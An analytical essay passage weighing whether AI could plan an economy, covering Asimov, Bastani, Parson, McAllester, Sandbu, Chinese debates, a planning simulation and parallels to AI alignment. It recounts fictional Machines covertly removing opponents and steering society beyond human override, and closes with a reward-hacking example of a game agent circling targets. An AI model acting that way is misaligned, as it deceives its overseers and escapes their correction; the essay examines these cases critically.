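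Calvin thinks the errors are deliberate. In her view, the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and destroying the Machines would cause the most disruption, so they are quietly moving their opponents out of important jobs while harming each of them as little as possible. She also thinks they may be steering people towards a different kind of society, perhaps a rural one or even a caste system, without telling anyone.

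Byerley calls this horrible. Calvin replies that humanity never controlled its future, because it was always at the mercy of the weather, war and economic forces it didn't understand. But unlike the Machines, the weather doesn't adjust to defeat people who build a dam. If Calvin is right, people can't get an explanation from the Machines or overrule them, and they have lost any say in what "harm" means.

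In the Independent Institute's *Can Artificial Intelligence Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem?*, the political scientist James Hanley argues that such Machines couldn't work because planners who replace voluntary exchange lose the source of their data, which is much the same reason Boettke and Candela give. That objection doesn't fit the story very well, since Asimov's consumers keep changing their minds about which flavours of yeast they like, and the Machines try to predict these fads. Asimov even includes a limit of the kind Hayek had in mind. Expert buyers grade cotton by feeling and listening to a tuft of it, and because no chemist knows exactly what they are testing, nobody can give the Machines the data to replace them.

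Hanley's question about who would program the Machines is harder to answer. Programmers would have to decide, for example, whether to value every life equally. Politicians would then keep asking for changes, such as protection for steel producers in their districts. In the story, lobbyists can't influence the Machines, but people who want to correct a mistake can't change them either.

### Falling costs and luxury communism

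Aaron Bastani, a British political commentator, is much more hopeful about automation. His book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) describes a future in which machines do the work and everyone lives in comfort. Bastani reserves the word "communism" for a society without work or scarcity, so he doesn't count the Soviet Union as an example.

Bastani's argument begins with digital information, which costs almost nothing to copy. He thinks other goods increasingly depend on information too. Better designs make solar power cheaper, for example, and biologists can grow meat from cells instead of raising animals. *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence?* (Dale, 2019) quotes his conclusion that "everything will become permanently cheaper". Bastani expects companies to resist this by using patents and copyright to keep goods scarce, because they need prices high enough to make a profit.

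Even when information can be copied for free, physical goods still require materials and equipment. Bastani recognizes that batteries and solar panels could strain supplies of lithium, copper and other minerals, and he proposes mining asteroids to meet the demand. According to Dale, Bastani treats asteroid mining as a precondition for the whole project. The iron in one asteroid, 16 Psyche, could be worth $10 quintillion, and Bastani estimates the mineral wealth of the asteroids at more than $100 billion for every person on Earth.

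These figures use prices from a world where metals are scarce. By Bastani's own argument, a huge new supply would push the price of iron close to zero. People would have plenty of useful iron, but they couldn't sell it for enough to live like billionaires.

Quillette's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), a review by a free-market economist, argues against Bastani that capitalism copes well with abundance. Supermarkets make money on cheap goods by selling many of them, and Google became rich while giving its search engine away. This is a good reply on falling prices, because they tend to destroy particular businesses rather than capitalism as a whole. It is less convincing on the mass unemployment that Bastani also predicts, because even a supermarket with very low prices needs customers with incomes.

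For the next few years, Bastani proposes that public bodies stop outsourcing and buy from local suppliers, giving preference to worker-owned firms. Some contracts might be open only to companies within ten kilometres. Regional state banks would lend to such firms, and central banks would aim for rising wages and affordable homes instead of low inflation. The state would also provide free basic services. The Pensive Quill's *Getting Lost on Road to Communist Utopia* (2020) quotes a passage in which these services would "take much of the national economy into public ownership".

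Bastani's programme gives far less detail on who would direct the machines once they did all the work. Even very productive robots can't use the same steel for both a hospital and a railway, so someone has to choose between them. The state banks would pursue "social value" as well as returns, which leaves open what social value is. Bastani also wants an "abundance index" to replace gross domestic product as the measure of a society's success. Featherstone, in *Aaron Bastani, ‘Fully Automated Luxury Communism’*, describes the index as a measure of how far a society can live in plenty without exhausting its workers or the planet. A planner would need to know how much plenty is worth giving up to reduce the strain on workers and the planet.

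In Bastani's defence, he didn't set out to describe an ideal communist society, as Radical Philosophy's *Fully automated luxury barbarism* points out. But Featherstone's main complaint also applies to the transition. If the owners of the new technology can profit from limiting access to it, it isn't clear why they would share it, and Bastani has no real theory of how people would make them.

### An economy directed by Max

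Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at UCLA, doubts that even unlimited computing power would end scarcity. Production needs materials, and people also want things that are scarce by nature, such as higher status than their neighbours. Parson's *Max* (2020) is a thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy where goods still have prices, people still have budgets, and some people still work, though far fewer than today.

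Parson assumes that Max can solve any well-defined calculation. He leaves consumers free to buy what they like, partly because their choices give Max information that it may have no other way to get. He then compares three versions of Max:

- Quantity Max tells every firm what to make and sends it the inputs, as a Soviet planner would.
- Price Max sets every price and lets firms decide how to respond.
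- Pigovian Max lets buyers and sellers agree on a price, then adds a tax or subsidy to each sale. (The name comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm other people.)

Parson rejects Quantity Max because human managers would still have private information and their own interests. They could cut quality or mistreat workers even if every delivery arrived on time. Price Max would avoid some of this, but would have to work out from scratch what markets already reveal. He therefore prefers the Pigovian version.

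Suppose a farmer would pay up to 150 for a load of fertilizer, the seller would accept as little as 90, and they agree on 100. If the fertilizer will do 30 worth of damage to a river, Max adds a charge of 30. The farmer still buys it, for 130, but another farmer who would pay only 120 does not. After subtracting the damage to the river, the first sale creates a gain of 150 − 90 − 30 = 30, of which 20 goes to the farmer and 10 to the seller. Because Max can estimate both sides' limits, it could take 9 of the farmer's 20 as tax without stopping the sale. An ordinary sales tax can't be adjusted so finely, and it prevents some sales that would have benefited both sides.

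Max could also tax away the extra profit that a monopoly earns, which would give firms less reason to seek monopolies. It might reward inventors directly instead of granting them patents. It could reduce inequality by charging poor buyers a little less and paying poor sellers a little more.

All this depends on good data. Parson thinks that sensors and company records could probably supply enough, but calls this assumption contestable where the knowledge is in people's heads. Buyers and sellers might also manipulate the price they report if they know that Max will adjust it. To catch them, Pigovian Max would sometimes have to do Price Max's calculations after all.

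### Choosing what Max maximizes

Deciding how much less a poor buyer should pay requires a complete theory of the good society, or at least some rule for comparing one person's gain with another's, while correcting a price for pollution doesn't require a complete theory. Parson doesn't want Max to assume that people benefit from whatever they buy, because they sometimes buy things that harm them or that they regret. He suggests that each person have a private AI assistant, "Mini-Max", which would learn what they value on reflection and give Max only the information it needs.

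Max would then add up everyone's welfare. Parson suggests that citizens or their representatives could control this calculation with about four numbers:

- how much extra weight to give people who are worse off
- how much the future counts compared with the present
- how cautious to be about risk
- how much material consumption counts compared with other things, such as the environment

In one common formula for the first of these, an extra dollar counts equally for everyone at a setting of 0. At a setting of 1, it counts twice as much for a person with half the income, and at a setting of 2, four times as much. A legislature or a citizens' jury could debate that choice much more easily than a plan with millions of products.

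The other choices would be harder to supervise. Parson worries that engineers and officials would make many technical decisions in turning the vote on four numbers into the price of a particular load of fertilizer. Anyone with slight influence over these decisions might become enormously rich, and Max's apparent neutrality would help hide that influence. Parson calls the choice of Max's goal an opportunity for profiteering "that overwhelms all others". Someone could easily disguise the steel tariff in Hanley's Independent Institute article as, say, a higher estimate of the damage done by foreign steel. Parson's safeguards are vigilance, as much transparency as possible and a way for people to appeal.

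He also worries about adjusting prices for each person. Max might reasonably charge a firm whose managers make its workers miserable. But grumpy people also make others miserable, and once Max can charge them for it, a government could have it penalize unpopular religious beliefs or disobedience, and the system could become a tyranny without forbidding anything.

Parson expects a country to adopt Max through an ordinary political decision only in a severe crisis. A government might instead take over planning systems that large companies had already built. These systems might not suit the job, since a system built to predict what people will click on hasn't necessarily learned what is good for them.

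Parson asks who should get what when most people no longer earn wages, but deliberately leaves the question open. The question matters even more if nobody works at all.

### McAllester's model

The computer scientist David McAllester goes further than Parson by removing people from both manufacturing and management. In his "total automation economy", humans only consume. He wants the economy to maximize consumption weighted by market price, so a product counts for more if people will pay more for it.

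The model has a list of goods and a list of production processes. Nature supplies some goods, such as land, at a fixed rate. Each process turns certain inputs into certain outputs, and running it twice as fast doubles both. The amount of good *i* left for consumers is:

*x*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ + Σₖ *z*ₖ(*Out*ₖᵢ − *In*ₖᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is nature's supply of the good, *z*ₖ is the rate at which process *k* runs, and *Out*ₖᵢ and *In*ₖᵢ are how much of the good the process makes and uses at a rate of 1. No *x*ᵢ can be negative, because industry can't use up more of a good than exists. McAllester calls a good "internal" if industry uses all of it and "external" if some reaches consumers.

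External goods have market prices, *p*ᵢ, at which consumers buy exactly what is available. Internal goods have no consumer price, so McAllester sets theirs to zero. He calls a plan optimal if no small feasible change to the production rates would raise the value of consumption at current prices.

His theorem, which he credits to Kantorovich, is that a plan passes this test exactly when the internal goods can be given shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process could make a profit.

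Suppose nature supplies 100 kilograms of metal a day, and robots use it to make fans and lamps. A fan sells for 6 and a lamp for 2. The shadow prices are 2 for a kilogram of metal and 4 for a motor.

| Process | Inputs | Cost of inputs | Value of product | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor factory | 2 kg of metal | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fan factory | 1 motor, 1 kg of metal | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Lamp factory | 1 kg of metal | 2 | 2 | 0 |
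| Wasteful fan factory | 1 motor, 2 kg of metal | 8 | 6 | −2 |

The first three processes break even and the wasteful factory stands idle, so the plan is optimal. If fans sold for 9, the fan factory would make a profit of 3 on each one. A central planner would find the same gain by comparing uses of the metal. A fan takes 3 kilograms of metal in all, which could make three lamps worth a total of 6, so switching that metal from lamps to a fan would gain 3. As the robots made more fans and fewer lamps, prices would change until there was nothing left to gain.

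A single AI planner and many AI agents, each running one factory for profit, would therefore agree on when to stop changing the plan. McAllester thinks this might also help explain why teams of AI agents are useful in general. But the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the plan. As in the pump workshop, an agent that breaks even on every lamp can't tell from prices alone whether to make 40 or 50. McAllester suggests improving production in small steps and remeasuring consumer prices as output changes.

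The test can also miss better plans because it considers only small changes. Motors add nothing to the score because no one has offered them to consumers, yet boat owners might pay 10 for one. The optimizer would have to put some motors on sale to measure that demand.

### Purchases as votes

McAllester compares buying something to voting for more of it. He acknowledges that rich people get more votes and that poor people's needs are often more urgent, but he sets fairness aside to study the mathematics.

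Under the break-even rule in his model, though, all the money consumers spend goes to whoever owns the metal. If the robots make 20 fans and 40 lamps, they use all 100 kilograms of metal and consumers spend 200, which is also what the metal is worth at its shadow price. That leaves no profit for the factories, and nobody earns a wage. Unless everyone owns a share of the metal, or the state taxes the owners and pays the public, most people have no money to vote with. Cockshott and Cottrell's rule of one token for each hour of work would give nobody any tokens, because the robots do all the work.

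Whoever sets people's incomes also decides what the economy should make. Suppose Ana spends all her income on bread and Ben spends all his on wine. Each of 100 plots of land can supply either one loaf or one bottle a day, and the robots currently make 60 loaves and 40 bottles. The price of a loaf is therefore Ana's income divided by 60, and the price of a bottle is Ben's income divided by 40. The optimizer considers moving one plot from wine to bread.

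| Ana's income | Ben's income | Price of a loaf | Price of a bottle | Change in score | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.63 | +0.63 | 75 loaves, 25 bottles |
| 50 | 50 | 0.83 | 1.25 | −0.42 | 50 loaves, 50 bottles |
| 25 | 75 | 0.42 | 1.88 | −1.46 | 25 loaves, 75 bottles |

In all three rows, Ana starts with 60 loaves and Ben with 40 bottles, their tastes and the land are the same, and the proposed change gives Ana one more loaf and leaves Ben with one bottle fewer. Yet the change counts as an improvement in the first row and a loss in the other two. No fixed measure of how well off Ana and Ben are can agree with all three rows, because it would have to rate the same change as both an improvement and a loss.

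For any one division of income, this example does have a matching measure. The optimizer behaves as if it were maximizing:

Ana's income × log(loaves) + Ben's income × log(bottles)

A person with three times the income gets three times the weight. With more goods and more complicated tastes, there may be no matching measure even when incomes stay the same.

An AI that took "maximize consumption weighted by price" to mean raising the total value of consumption over time could succeed without producing another loaf. Since Ana and Ben spend everything, that total always equals their combined income of 100, whatever the robots make, and doubling both incomes would double it. McAllester's test avoids this problem because it judges each small change at the prices at that moment.

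McAllester suggests that prices would reflect people's values better if everyone had the same basic income. That would be much fairer than leaving everything to the owner of the land, but he notes that health affects how much people's needs matter. If Ben's bottles contain medicine and he needs 70 a day, an equal income will get him only 50. To get him 70, someone has to raise his income to 70 and cut Ana's to 30, or take medicine out of the market.

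Shalizi asks for relative weights in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. McAllester gets them from shoppers, so planners don't have to compare fans with lamps. But his model has no rule for setting the shoppers' incomes, and it gives no weight to things that nobody can buy separately, such as clean air. A charge like Pigovian Max's could correct the second problem, but someone would have to put a value on clean air.

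Public ownership of the land and machines would let a government pay everyone an income, but it wouldn't determine who could challenge the amount. In *AI Socialism*, Chapman (2026) raises a similar problem with the activist Zhao Levi's proposal for a democratic AI "caretaker" that would do most necessary work. Chapman asks who can inspect the main AI system's errors, or leave the system, if one organization controls it.

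Chapman's own plan begins with elected councils of workers, who could also bargain over how employers use AI. A fully automated economy would have no workers to elect these councils, and citizens could no longer apply pressure by going on strike. Chapman would also give seats to patients, tenants and others affected by the system, and let independent researchers and competing public services test it. Those parts of the plan could survive full automation, as long as the people who check the system don't depend on it for their incomes.

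## The 2026 case for planning by AI

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, who comments on European economics for the *Financial Times*, argued that AI could make a planned economy realistic for the first time. He thinks AI could become "the handmaid of the socialist planned economy" if it fulfils even part of its promise, and that the common expectation of a more intense capitalism may be a failure of imagination. INDEP, an international network for democratic planning, reprints the passage in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), and puts the claim more strongly than Sandbu, who wrote "might" and "could".

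Sandbu's central claim is that AI could collect prices and quantities from enormous numbers of transactions, and might eventually do without prices by predicting who wants or needs each thing and who can make it at what cost. His evidence includes the uncanny ability of online algorithms to work out what people like. The economist Craig Pirrong quotes the claim to attack it in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*.

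Sandbu suggests that AI could estimate the numbers that go into the planners' equations, which answers Hayek more directly than Lange's 1967 essay did. Prediction might also help planners detect false reports. If a tractor factory received 100 tons of steel and shipped tractors containing 85, it probably has about 15 tons left, even if its manager reports otherwise. An AI system could make such comparisons for every factory every day, although managers would presumably look for ways to fool it.

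### Chinese proposals

According to Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм* ("AI Communism"), some Chinese economists, including some involved in state planning, believe AI can fix the failures of Soviet planning. The Russian news item, from August 2026, retells an article in *The Economist* and names none of the economists. In this account, goods kept running out because Gosplan could not analyse what people chose to buy. AI could match supply to demand as conditions changed. The state would hold the AI tools, which would keep them from private monopolies. Production would meet everyone's basic needs, so even unemployment would no longer be frightening.

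Vesti.ru cites the pyramids of canned seaweed in Soviet shops as an example of the old problem. Planners had ordered large quantities for 1981–1985 because seaweed was cheap, but hardly anyone wanted it. AI might have forecast the weak demand, but the surplus was easy to see without it, and better forecasts would not have given shop managers the power to cancel the next delivery.

The idea is older than the current AI boom. Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, made an earlier case for planning, which Conversable Economist discusses. An essay from the University at Buffalo quotes the Chinese legal scholar Feng Xiang, who has argued that AI offers an alternative to market signals, but the essay argues that AI systems lack the right information at the right times, and always will.

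Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, heard a different argument from Marxist economists in China. They expect automation to eliminate scarcity, the hardest problem in planning, rather than expecting AI to calculate a plan. His column appeared in September 2026 in *KI in China* (Varoufakis 2026), and in English as *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* in Pearls and Irritations.

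Their reasoning begins with Marx's view that only human labour creates value. When machines replace workers, goods become cheaper and profits shrink, so investors move their money from industry into property and other assets that yield rent. Varoufakis calls this the "rent trap". The Chinese economists argue that AI is making the trap worse in the United States, while Chinese companies are automating whole supply chains with open-source AI that even a small manufacturer can afford. If every industry stops needing labour at once, goods will still be useful but will have almost no exchange value. A state that does not depend on profits could let this happen and share out the goods.

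McAllester's model of an economy without workers suggests a problem with this argument. Its goods required no labour, but metal was still scarce, and the metal's owner received everything consumers spent. Full automation could therefore make rent the only kind of income instead of abolishing rent. Public ownership of land and minerals would change who received it. Varoufakis ends with a similar worry, asking whether the Chinese state would use the gains for human flourishing and then wither away, or produce a parasitic elite.

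### What the Chinese government has done

The Chinese government's recent measures on AI deal with how fast to automate. The authorities urged local governments and state companies to put thousands of robots to work by the end of the year, according to an *Economist* editorial of 6 August that Stenlund (2026) summarizes in *AI kan hota Kinas kommunistparti*. On 23 October the State Council, China's cabinet, urged local officials to be careful about how widely and quickly they introduce AI in industries that employ many people. Farquharson (2026) writes in *China's AI Jobs Problem* that such a clear official request to slow down is new, although the government still strongly favours spreading AI.

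Officials set the goals for both measures, and neither measure involves an AI system deciding what factories should produce. The goals conflict because robots raise productivity and make up for a shrinking workforce but can also put people out of work. Youth unemployment is already about 15 percent. Stenlund reports that Chinese economists have discussed taxing AI companies or paying a basic income, but that President Xi Jinping has opposed extensive welfare payments. The promise that nobody need fear unemployment depends at least as much on what the government decides about such policies as on the quality of the forecasts.

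### Can AI learn from prices that nobody pays?

Pirrong's best argument is that AI planning would destroy its own source of data. Sandbu wants AI to learn from market transactions, but if AI allocates resources, those transactions will stop. Similarly, trading programs can extract information from share prices only because investors have already put it there by buying and selling.

*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, makes a related argument that the economic knowledge of large AI models is "derivative" because they compress patterns from data that markets produced. According to the preprint, the models lack a record of opportunity costs, meaning what people would have given up to get something else, and only competitive bidding reveals these costs.

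Suppose a town buys 1,000 loaves a day at 3 tokens each, and the price has never changed. An AI system could probably predict tomorrow's sales almost exactly. Then the flour supply halves. If most families would pay 10 tokens for a loaf, the planners should send more flour quickly. If most would switch to rice once a loaf cost 3.50, they don't need to. The sales records would be the same in both cases, so the AI system couldn't determine from them which case applies.

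Public shops can raise prices to gauge demand, just as private shops do in a market, and Cockshott and Cottrell's planners rely on this. The planners could also run small trials in a few shops or ask people. For bread, then, they need real choices by consumers but not private bakeries.

Ovens and flour mills are harder to plan because consumers don't buy them. Bakeries could bid for them with limited budgets, as firms do in Benanav's economy, and the bids would provide some of the missing information. Pirrong's objection is therefore strongest against the boldest part of Sandbu's claim, that AI could replace prices altogether. A planner who keeps some prices can partly answer it, although managers may bid less carefully with public money than owners do with their own.

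Electricity markets already combine the two approaches. In parts of the United States, as Pirrong describes on Streetwise Professor, a regional operator collects offers from power stations and bids from buyers for each place and time, sometimes every five minutes. A computer then works out which stations should run. Suppose the region needs 100 megawatts, and three stations offer 60 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, 50 at $30 and 40 at $80. The computer runs the first station fully, takes 40 megawatts from the second and leaves the third idle. Pirrong notes the resemblance to Lange's scheme. The operator does the calculation centrally, but the costs it uses come from companies that lose money if they offer power too cheaply.

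Pirrong is less convincing when he says AI is tied to the past because it learns from old data, and can't keep up when a machine breaks or a worker finds a better way to use it. A model's training does end on some date, but the model can still read this morning's repair reports if someone files them. Getting that information is the harder problem. Companies struggle to learn what their own employees know, and Pirrong sees no reason why AI would make this easy for an entire economy. He also asks how AI would learn how much a person values free time compared with more goods, which can change from day to day.

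In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, an essay prompted by a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, the economist Lynne Kiesling separates computation, which is processing data, from economic calculation, which is judging what to give up to get something else. She argues that such judgements depend on what people care about, and that AI has no preferences of its own about the outcome. She quotes Stephen Phelan's remark that "humans tell the AI what to care about."

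Kiesling concludes that AI can't perform economic calculation without human input. Most socialist planners could accept that, since they want people to supply the goals. The dispute is over whether the input has to come from trade between private owners, or whether votes, surveys and purchases from public shops would be enough. Kiesling thinks the distinction rules out Lange's hope of reproducing market results by planning, but she has no firm view on how the economy should otherwise be divided between market and state.

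New products are a further difficulty. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a column by the Dutch pension investor APG, answers Sandbu with the example of the iPhone. Consumers weren't asking for one in 2006, so records of what they wanted wouldn't have led a planner to it. The column accepts that AI could also design and test new products, but somebody would have to decide which ideas to fund and which failures to give a second chance.

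The preprint adds evidence from 127 companies built around AI between 2022 and 2024. It uses a Cox model, which estimates how a company's features affect its risk of closing at any given time. Dependence on an outside model provider and the number of times a company changed direction both significantly predicted survival. These results provide little evidence about planning because the data include no planned economy for comparison. The preprint's other example, the 2024 shortage of AI chips and the overcapacity that followed, is awkward for its argument because markets produced both.

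### Who would control the data

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, worries more about power. In *Would AI-enabled communism work?* (The Jordan Times, 2023), he grants for the sake of argument that AI could do all the data collection and computing that markets do, which he calls "a very big if", but argues that concentrating that much power in a central authority would still be dangerous. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible.

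This argument about oversight applies even if Sandbu is right about everything else, and it also applies to companies. Acemoglu pointed out that Google and Microsoft were already centralizing information, and that much of humanity might end up getting its information from a single model. He concluded that defending decentralization might now require more regulation, which reverses the lesson many readers took from Hayek. APG's columnist imagines the extreme case, in which one AI company controls much of production and works closely with the government. That would be close to central planning, even without a vote for socialism.

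In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig broadly expect AI to make central decisions more efficient when it can turn local know-how into data and let one decision-maker process much more of it. A supermarket manager who knows that a nearby school is holding a fair on Saturday has a reason to order the sausages herself. If head office's software has data on the fair and can place the order, that reason disappears. This shift could happen inside large private companies without any move towards socialism.

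By July 2026 Acemoglu was less sure whether AI would lead to centralization or decentralization. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that no company can control the technology because free, open models are only months behind the best private ones. Acemoglu put the probability that the makers of large models don't end up dominant at about 30 percent, but admitted that he was making the number up. He still thought that training one model on as much data as possible was a centralizing approach, and preferred more specialized models, which he said were more common in China than in the United States.

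Vesti.ru treats the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models as a sign that AI would serve everyone. But a citizen who downloads the planner's model still lacks the planner's data about factories and households, and has no authority to change an order. To check a plan, independent researchers would need the data as well as the model, and some way to make officials respond to their findings.

### A simulated contest between planner and market

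*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies and reports that the planner beat both in every one. Each economy had 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner received a slightly inaccurate estimate of demand and used an input-output table to calculate the output needed from every sector. In the ordinary market, firms produced more when they expected better margins, and prices rose or fell with shortages over ten rounds. The second market, the "meta-market", had smoother prices and a larger fixed reserve of supply.

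A separate part of the program scored each result on eleven kinds of harm, including unmet demand, inequality, poor quality, corruption, pollution and violations of rights, with lower scores being better. It added up the scores using random weights, because people disagree about what matters most.

| Simulated economies | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
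| 5 held back for testing | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 additional ones | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner also won with every set of weights. But the program placed each firm in a sector at random, and with 140 firms and 150 sectors, a given sector had a (149/150)¹⁴⁰, or about 39 percent, chance of getting no firm. In one representative economy, 61 sectors (40.7 percent) had none. Normally, a high price for shoes would attract somebody to make them. Here the planner could order output from all 150 sectors, but no firm could move into an empty one, so empty sectors had to rely on some informal supply and a reserve equal to 10 percent of demand, or 22 percent in the meta-market.

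The scoring then magnified this difference. The program labelled some sectors essential and gave extra weight to unmet demand for their goods. The planner had these labels and a rule to meet at least 94 percent of demand in essential sectors whenever capacity allowed. The markets had no similar rule. An empty essential sector also counted twice, once under essential goods and again under total unmet demand.

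In a simulated fuel and transport crisis, the planner left 8 percent of essential demand unmet, the ordinary market 78 percent and the meta-market 67 percent. Unmet essential demand carried roughly 13 percent of the weight on average, if the random weights were spread evenly over all possible combinations. On that assumption, the scores break down like this:

| Source of the score | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
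|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet essential demand | 0.010 | 0.101 | 0.087 |
| The other ten harms | 0.096 | 0.202 | 0.170 |
| Total | 0.106 | 0.303 | 0.257 |

About half of the planner's lead comes from one of the eleven harms, the one its rule targeted. A market with emergency stocks or rationing might have done much better.

The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. It had no way to represent forced labour, so a planner that used it would still have received a perfect score from a judge who cared only about rights. The paper's search for conditions that would defeat the planner included attacks ranging from bad data to corruption, but it could not find rights abuses either.

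Another flaw is that the program scored the planner by comparing the total output of each good with what consumers wanted, although industry uses up part of that output. In Cockshott and Cottrell's example of a country that produces bread and oil, consumers want 500 barrels but the wells must produce 3,000. If the wells could produce only 2,600, the bakeries would take 2,000 and the wells about 433, leaving consumers 167. The simulation would compare 2,600 barrels with a demand for 500 and record no shortage. The market firms had a different unfair advantage because they didn't have to buy inputs from one another.

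Fernández Salguero also tested whether people would gain by exaggerating their needs. In the test, 1,500 participants received goods in proportion to their reports, with penalties for reports that differed from an audit estimate. On average, liars did worse than they would have by telling the truth. But everyone lied at once, so the exaggerations largely cancelled out. The same formula gives a different result if one person with an average need of 1 reports 1.2 while everyone else is honest. That person receives 1.2 units and, if the audit estimate is accurate, incurs a penalty of only 0.017, coming out about 18 percent ahead. The larger penalty starts at an exaggeration of 24 percent, so a liar can gain by staying below it, much like a Soviet manager who kept false claims small enough to avoid attention.

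Fernández Salguero acknowledges most of these problems, including the empty sectors, the fixed rights score and everyone lying together, and concludes that the simulation checks a piece of software and does not show that planning works better. Fernández Salguero also proposes giving both systems the same technology, letting firms enter new sectors and calculating rights violations from events such as surveillance or unfair rationing.

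Even with those changes, the simulation would not test Sandbu's main claim unless its planner also had to discover demand. The program gave the planner the true demand with random error added, so its estimates were off by about 3 percent on average. It also supplied the real input-output table, every sector's capacity and a regional average of "hidden" local information, so it did not address Hayek's question of how a planner could ever obtain such figures.

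### One agent or many

Companies and households could also use AI agents to make their own decisions without a central planner. In *Worse Together* (November 2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings in which people shared resources, and compared using a single agent for everybody with giving each user a separate agent. Groups did worse with separate agents.

For example, suppose ten farmers share a reservoir that can supply 100 units of water a week without running dry. An agent working for one farmer has a reason to take 15 units instead of 10, because that farmer gets all the extra water and the other nine bear most of the resulting shortage. If all ten agents do this, the reservoir runs dry. An agent that serves all ten farmers has a reason to limit the total to 100 units.

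The result gives some support to central decisions about shared resources, but the four simulated settings are much simpler than an economy. A single agent acting for ten farmers would also need a rule for dividing the water between a rice grower and an olive grower, and the farmers would need a way to replace the agent if it favoured somebody. The farmers could instead keep their own agents and agree on a quota of 10 units each, with a meter on every pump. That would protect the reservoir without requiring one agent to know what each farmer wants to grow.

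## How far planning and AI alignment share their problems

People who train an AI system and people who plan an economy both have to choose a goal, find a way to measure it, and stay able to correct the result. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the comparison directly, including "the difficulty of central planning" among its objections to designing AI to serve everyone's combined preferences. The table compares the main cases with a present-day AI model, which a developer trains on text and then adjusts using ratings and tests.

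| Case | Goal | Who chose it | Source of data | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet output targets | Tons, pieces or rubles | Party leaders and planners | Factory managers | Planners and Party officials |
| Kantorovich's optimal plan | Most output in set proportions | The state | Enterprises | The state |
| OGAS | National production targets | The Politburo | Factory computing centres | Political leaders and planners |
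| Cybersyn | Each factory near its own capability | Engineers and managers | Managers, by telex | The factory first by design, head office at once in practice |
| Cockshott and Cottrell | Consumer demand and voted budgets | Shoppers and voters | Workplaces and shops | Voters and citizens chosen by lot |
| Benanav | Many goals without a single score | Voters and elected boards | A public ledger | Voters, boards and committees |
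| McAllester | Consumption weighted by price | The designer, with shoppers setting the weights | Market prices | Left open |
| Trained AI model | Rewards and written principles | The developer | Text, ratings and tests | Mostly the developer |

### Choosing a goal for people who disagree

Soviet economists argued over what a national plan should maximize, and alignment researchers have a very similar argument. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates the technical problem of making a system follow certain rules from the normative problem of choosing the rules. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a governance question of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

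The usual argument for adding up preferences relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that each person and the AI system choose consistently under uncertainty, that people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system must then score an outcome *x* with a weighted sum:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

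Here *U*₁ is the first person's own score for the outcome and *w*₁ is the weight that person gets. The theorem does not determine the weights, and Harsanyi needed a separate argument to make them equal. In McAllester's automated economy, people's incomes had the same function as these weights.

AI developers often combine people's preferences without choosing how to weight them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they favour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof that pooling many people's comparisons amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

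Suppose 60 out of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70 percent. Training therefore favours B, although most raters prefer A. If the developer had left out C, A would have won. Whoever set the order of the votes on Benanav's housing board had a similar power.

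An AI assistant can handle disagreement more easily than a planner can, because one model can help a vegetarian and a butcher in different ways, while a planner has to settle on one plan for everyone.

### Measuring the goal

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares writing a reward for an AI system to writing a contract, a comparison that goes back to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). In economics, someone who hires an agent would ideally write a complete contract, which states what the agent gets for every action in every circumstance. The agent would then have no reason to do anything the employer didn't want.

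Nobody can write a contract that covers every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. It doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. With only twenty circumstances that might or might not occur, a complete contract would have to cover more than a million combinations. Some circumstances go unforeseen, others cost too much to write down, and a court may have no way to check the rest.

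Rewards for AI are incomplete for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete reward would need the right score for every possible reply to every possible request. A Soviet target in tons was also incomplete, and a director who made only heavy pots exploited what it left out.

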